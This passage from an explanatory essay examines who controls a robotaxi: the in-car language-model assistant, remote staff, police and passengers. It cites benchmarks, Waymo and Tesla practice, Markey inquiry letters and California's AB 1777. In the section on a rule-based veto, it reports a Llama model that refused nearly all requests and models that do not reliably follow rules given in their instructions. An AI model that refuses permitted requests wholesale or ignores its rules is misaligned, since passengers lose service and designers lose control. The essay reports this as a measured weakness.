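| Afroze and colleagues | Choose the researchers' answer from seven | 40.1% to 89.1% |
| You and colleagues | Drive safely and respond correctly to an unsafe request | 3 of 36 runs, across six systems |
| Qu and colleagues | Refuse or hold an unsafe request | 23 of 23 |

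The 161 scenarios include dangerous commands, ambiguous requests and requests for functions the car lacks, so a model that made two mistakes could still have handled every dangerous command correctly. Qu and colleagues also count a command as blocked if the system only holds it for clarification. In the seven-answer benchmark, asking for clarification when the right answer was to refuse counts as a disagreement, even though the car would not have moved.

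The score in *Language2Drive* is low because the task is harder. In the seven-answer benchmark, a language model's task ends once it answers "refuse", whereas a driving model still has to get through the traffic. A fair comparison would give the systems the same sentences from the same speakers in the same traffic, then check both the answer and the driving.

*VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test by having language models drive simulated cars while dealing with passengers' requests. GPT-5.6 Sol operated the cabin equipment best but reached its destination on only 20% of the tasks with a single model-driven car. The highest rate on those tasks was 65%, by Qwen3.8-Max. A company should therefore not assume that a model that handles passengers well can also be trusted to drive.

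### A veto outside the model

Afroze and colleagues conclude that a language model should not be the final authority on safety. They want an independent layer of rules between the model and the car to check every command against the permissions and the state of the vehicle. If the model issued a command to unlock the doors at 60 miles an hour, the rules would block it, whatever the passenger had said.

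Language models don't always follow rules placed in their instructions. When the researchers added the rules to the smaller Llama model's instructions, its agreement rose from 29.2% to 40.1%, but the number of commands it wrongly executed also rose, from three to six, because it no longer refused nearly everything. The driving system built on Jev has a similar weakness. Its instructions forbid any action that would lead to a crash or near-crash when a safe one exists, and it followed them in 98.7% of such decisions in the merging tests. A rule written in ordinary code would apply every time, as long as the code was correct and had accurate information.

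Such a rule can be short enough for engineers to test thoroughly, which is also why Carey wanted a small, separate shutdown module. In the father's case, one rule might keep the car within the speed limit and another might set a minimum gap to the vehicle ahead. The language model could then badly misjudge his request without making the car speed or tailgate.

But a veto can only prevent actions. When the simulated taxi misinterpreted "stop" as a request for comfort, it proposed driving more gently, which is harmless, so no reasonable rule would block it. Passengers therefore still need a stop button that doesn't depend on a language model.

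A veto also works only when a safe option remains. The system built on Jev crashed 12 times in the merging tests, and according to Qu and colleagues, a strict filter would have changed the choice that led to the crash in only one case. In eight of the others, a car was trapped near the end of a slip road and every option had looked dangerous for several steps, so it was too late for a rule to help.

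The rules also depend on the car having accurate information. If the car mistakes the daughter for an adult, it won't apply a rule about children to her. Designers should therefore base the rules on speed and position where they can, because a car can measure these much more reliably than it can identify a voice. They also need to plan exceptions for emergencies such as a fire, when keeping the doors locked would be disastrous.

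The simplest protection is to leave a function out of the assistant. If the assistant cannot change the car's speed, nothing the father or his daughter says to it can make the car go faster.

### What riders can say in a Waymo or a Tesla

Waymo and Tesla seem to have mostly taken this approach. An assistant that only answers questions can misinform a passenger, but it doesn't move the car. One that sets the destination changes where the trip ends and leaves the driving to the ADS. One that can make the car speed up or change lanes affects everyone nearby, so it needs much stricter checks.

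The Gemini assistant in Waymo's Ojai answers questions and also takes spoken requests to pull over, which the ADS carries out. Riders change their destination in the app, and Waymo's published instructions list no spoken command for choosing a speed or a lane.

Tesla's support page for its robotaxis lists no spoken command for stopping, changing the destination or altering how the car drives, though the page may be incomplete.

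Letting people ask aloud for a stop makes sense because it helps passengers who are blind or can't reach the screen. It also means the daughter can ask the car to pull over because she has seen an ice-cream van. Gemini could reasonably check with the adults before acting on that request, provided it doesn't also check first when a child says she feels sick.

If the companies later let passengers influence the driving by voice, they should start with requests to drive more gently. The father's request is harder to justify, because granting it could endanger other road users to save him half a minute. For now, if he thinks the underground would be quicker, he can ask an Ojai to pull over and let them out.

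## When the company, remote staff or police overrule the passenger

Shortly before 4 a.m. on September 3, 2026, Waymo pulled over one of its cars in San Francisco's Richmond District with a boy and a girl inside. Police then made what they called a "high-risk vehicle stop", detained both passengers and found a loaded AR-style rifle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026). A ghost gun has no serial number, so police cannot easily trace it.

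Waymo stopped the car, and the police made the arrests. A company spokesperson said that Waymo had detected a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm" and alerted emergency services. *Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) reports that the police also say the tip came from Waymo. It is unclear whether software or an employee first noticed the rifle. Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* suggests that staff may review footage after the car's sensors flag something, but presents this only as the writer's understanding.

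An employee was more clearly involved in a case in San Mateo in July. According to *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (Katsuyama, 2026), a Waymo representative told police that two passengers appeared on the internal camera to be drunk and firing a gun out of the window, but the guns were toys.

### The right to end a ride

Waymo cited its contract with customers, rather than criminal law, to justify the San Francisco stop. A robotaxi company sets conditions for using its cars and can stop serving people who break them. Zoox, for example, may end a ride if a passenger unbuckles and ignores the reminder. Waymo also controls the car, so it could probably tell the boy and girl to leave even if neither had accepted its terms. California's ban on minors riding alone may have given Waymo another reason for the stop.

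The company's right to end a ride does not allow it to hold the passenger until police arrive. That would need a separate justification, such as preventing serious harm. If a passenger commits a small breach, such as smoking, or is a teenager riding alone, the company should usually finish the trip and deal with the account holder afterwards. A loaded rifle is different because people at the destination could be in danger when the car arrives.

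### What remote staff can do

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. In February 2026 he sent seven companies a letter with 14 questions, according to his office. Most of the companies replied that their staff give remote assistance, meaning advice or permission, and never drive the cars. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so.

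In an example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a remote agent suggested a path to a car, but the car's software had spotted a cyclist about to cross that path, so the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up and rejoined traffic with the agent's help.

A short delay can cause a crash if remote staff are steering the car, but their advice can safely arrive a little late. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. If an agent abroad were driving, the picture would have to reach her and her command would have to return, so the car would travel about 22 feet before responding, plus the distance it covered while she reacted.

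The three robotaxi companies described their staff's powers to Markey as follows.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto | United States |
| Suggest a path | Yes, but the software can reject it | Yes, and staff can change the path | Yes, but the software decides whether and how to follow it |
| Drive the car directly | No | As a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour | No |
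| Change the destination | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Lock or unlock the doors | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

Tesla's direct control is remote driving, though staff may begin it only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the road at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles. Waymo said in February that it had never used this tool outside training. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the industry calls them.

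The companies also assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. His office replied that a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into an incident involving a Waymo "casts doubt on this claim". The software's refusal is supposed to protect passengers from an agent's mistakes, but some mistakes are hard for it to catch. The software asks an agent what a sign or a person's gesture means when it can't tell reliably, so it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

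### Can staff refuse a passenger or send the car elsewhere?

Tesla's operators can change a car's destination or a waypoint, according to the company's letter. They can't choose which car to connect to, because Tesla's internal software assigns them to cars that need help. But the letter doesn't mention any requirement to get the rider's agreement before changing the destination.

Waymo and Zoox told Markey a good deal about how staff help the car through traffic, but very little about what staff may do to a passenger's trip. Waymo wrote that its agents respond to requests from the driving software and do not watch over particular cars. This describes ordinary remote assistance but does not explain how the company came to pull over the car with the rifle. Either the software requested help after something in the cabin triggered an alert, or some employees have powers that the letter does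 not describe.

None of the three letters sets out when staff may refuse a passenger's lawful request. An agent could turn down a request to go back for a forgotten bag, and the passenger would not know whether the refusal was based on a safety rule, a company policy or the agent's own judgement. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox all keep records of what their remote staff do. They could easily give passengers the part about their own ride, with the reason for any refusal.

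Waymo also has few agents for the number of cars it runs. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, had revealed at a Senate hearing earlier in February that some worked there, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An American unit, the Event Response Team, handles collisions and deals with police and riders in serious incidents.

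Waymo's software resolves most of its queries before an agent answers, and the average reply takes seconds, so this ratio is less alarming than it looks. But Markey had also asked for the worst case, which would matter much more to a passenger caught in a citywide breakdown, and Waymo gave only averages and medians. Tesla and Zoox gave neither staff numbers nor response times.

### Police stops and emergency orders

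A driverless car has to work out from its sensors that police want it to stop. Flashing lights and a siren directly behind are fairly distinctive, and the Waymo in San Bruno pulled over for officers in 2025. A hand signal is much harder to interpret. The software has to notice the person, decide whether he is directing traffic or waving to a friend, work out which vehicle he means and then follow his gesture instead of a green light. Waymo's November 2026 recall over officers directing traffic by hand shows that its cars could not do this reliably.

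California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to give officials another way to reach the car, through a person at the company. The same law created notices for driverless cars' traffic violations. Its emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

From that date, companies running cars without a human operator on board must keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice device, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The device must work inside and outside the car, Assemblymember Ting's office said when the bill became law in 2024. An official who uses it must be able to reach a remote human operator within 30 seconds, under Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code (Counsel Stack). Covington warns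 that federal law may override the device requirement because NHTSA regulates vehicle design.

The operator must be able to "immobilize the autonomous vehicle", let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. The word "or" leaves some doubt about whether a company needs all three abilities. If a robotaxi is standing in a lane where a firefighter needs to run a hose, an operator who can only immobilise it can't help her. The California DMV says officials must also have access to a car's manual override if it has one, so the firefighter might be able to move a Waymo with a steering wheel herself.

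The 30-second limit will be hardest to meet when many cars stop at once. Suppose a power cut strands 200 Waymos, an official at each one calls at the same moment, and every call takes two minutes. According to February's figures, at most about 35 of the agents on duty were in the United States, where the whole Event Response Team works. If no other agents could take these calls, the last official would wait about ten minutes.

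Officials can also send a company an *emergency geofencing message*, an electronic order that marks out an area for its cars to avoid. According to CalMatters' *AB 1777*, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, and a car deep inside the area may take longer to drive out. The instruction lasts for the period the official sets, plus any extension, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

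A passenger heading for a house inside the area will have to get out before reaching it. If she is already in the area, the car will normally take her out of it, whether or not she wants to leave. In a wildfire she would usually choose to leave, but she may want to stay if her father is alone in a house two streets away.

### Is he really a police officer?

A woman is going home in a Waymo at 2 a.m. when an unmarked car comes up behind her with a light flashing on its dashboard. A man in a dark jacket leans out and signals her car to stop. She doesn't believe he is a police officer.

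If she were driving, she could slow down, switch on her hazard lights and drive on to a petrol station with other people around, calling 911 on the way to ask whether an officer was behind her. This would carry some risk, because police may treat the delay as defiance. But California's basic offence of fleeing the police requires an intent to evade them, a distinctively marked police car and an officer in a distinctive uniform. A cautious driver followed by an unmarked car would have a fairly good defence to that charge.

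A passenger cannot keep the car moving. If the software interprets a light as a police signal, the car will probably pull over wherever it finds a safe place, which may be on a dark, empty street. The passenger can call 911, press the help button and stay inside.

A remote agent can look through the cameras, ask the man for his name and agency, and ring the police dispatcher on a number the company already has. But the voice device also lets the man reach the agent quickly, so an impostor who sounds confident could tell the agent to keep the car where it is or move it round the corner. The agent should therefore confirm who is speaking before using any of the powers the statute requires him to have.

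The car can't check a badge, but the company knows exactly where the car is, which a frightened driver might not. The company could send the location to the dispatcher as soon as the passenger objected, and the dispatcher could say whether any officer was making a stop there. Meanwhile the car should slow down, put on its hazard lights and continue to the nearest well-lit public place, unless the man has blocked the road or there is an obvious emergency. The outside handles should stay locked until the dispatcher has answered the agent.

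Genuine officers would lose a little time. Suppose impostors make ten out of 10,000 robotaxi stops, and passengers doubt one genuine officer in 20. If each doubt delays the stop by a minute, genuine officers lose about eight hours in total, which seems reasonable if it protects even a few of the ten passengers stopped by impostors. A fleeing robber could abuse the rule by pretending to have doubts, but he would gain only a minute in a slow car whose position the police already knew.

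### The case for central control

A passenger knows what is happening around her own car, but she can't know that a gas main has broken half a mile ahead, while firefighters and the company may. If each passenger could insist on her route, a few cars could block the road that an ambulance needed, with no drivers to wave out of the way. A single order to the fleet reroutes all the cars at once.

The gun case supports central control for a different reason. A taxi driver who saw the rifle in his mirror would have had to decide whether to stop, keep driving or secretly call for help, while at risk of being shot. Waymo's staff could make that decision remotely, with no driver at risk. Remote decisions also leave records, which investigators can use to find out who gave an order and why.

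These are good reasons to let officials close roads and companies stop a dangerous ride, but much weaker reasons to let staff choose where a particular adult goes. A gas leak justifies keeping her out of one street, not taking her to an address that an agent prefers.

### The civil-liberties objection

The same powers can make a taxi a police tool. Cabin cameras monitor people who have done nothing wrong, and a company that reports what the cameras show may set off an armed stop. In San Mateo, the apparent gun was a toy. No harm to the two teenagers was reported, but officers who expect a gun may shoot someone who reaches for a phone, and the passenger bears most of the risk of the company's mistake.

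American constitutional limits on searches bind the government and generally don't apply to a company that looks through its own cameras on its own initiative. Police could therefore learn things from a robotaxi company that they would have needed legal grounds to find out themselves. If officers ask the company to watch a particular person, however, the company may be acting for them, in which case the limits apply.

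Tesla's staff can remotely lock the doors and change the destination. California requires an operator to be able to immobilise a car or move it at an official's direction, and the requirement sets no limit on distance. Together, such powers could let an officer have a passenger driven to a police station without ever meeting her. The legislature probably had blocked roads in mind, and there is no evidence that police have used the statute this way, but it would still be wise to state a distance limit in the statute.

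Emergency orders could also keep people away from a demonstration. Other marchers could walk or take a bus, but a disabled woman who relies on robotaxis might have no other way to get there. Orders must have a set duration, which gives some protection because an official has to choose to extend them. Publishing each order after it ends, with its boundaries and reason, would let journalists and courts see whether officials had used a power meant for fires to control a protest.

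Central control is still justified despite this objection, because an evacuation cannot wait for a judge. But the objection shows that power over the road and power over the passenger need separate rules. An official at the scene should be able to clear a street at once. Police should need the same legal grounds as for an arrest before they have a company hold or deliver a passenger, and an officer should come to the car.

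### Whose order comes first

When instructions conflict, the car could follow this order, from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| Instruction | When it should give way |
|---|---|
| The software's refusal to hit someone | Never, whoever gives the order |
| A confirmed police or fire order to stop, move or keep out | If obeying would put people in the car in immediate danger |
| A passenger's request to stop and get out | If the place is dangerous, the passenger is too young to be left there, or police are lawfully detaining her |
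| The company's rules on conduct | If the breach is minor and can wait until the trip ends |
| The passenger's chosen destination | If any of the claims above conflicts with it |

Police and fire orders rank above the passenger's wishes because they protect people outside the car, whom she may not be able to see. These orders need confirming only when there is real doubt, and a firefighter in front of a burning building should not have to wait while someone calls her dispatcher. The passenger's request to get out ranks above the company's rules because the company can bill her later for anything she owes, such as a cleaning fee.

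This order can produce uncomfortable results. Suppose the boy and girl with the rifle had asked to get out before the police arrived. The company's rules would have justified ending their ride, but locking them in would have been a serious step, and someone with a loaded rifle could soon have forced a way out. Waymo would have done better to let them go, keep other cars away from the street and tell the police which way they had walked.
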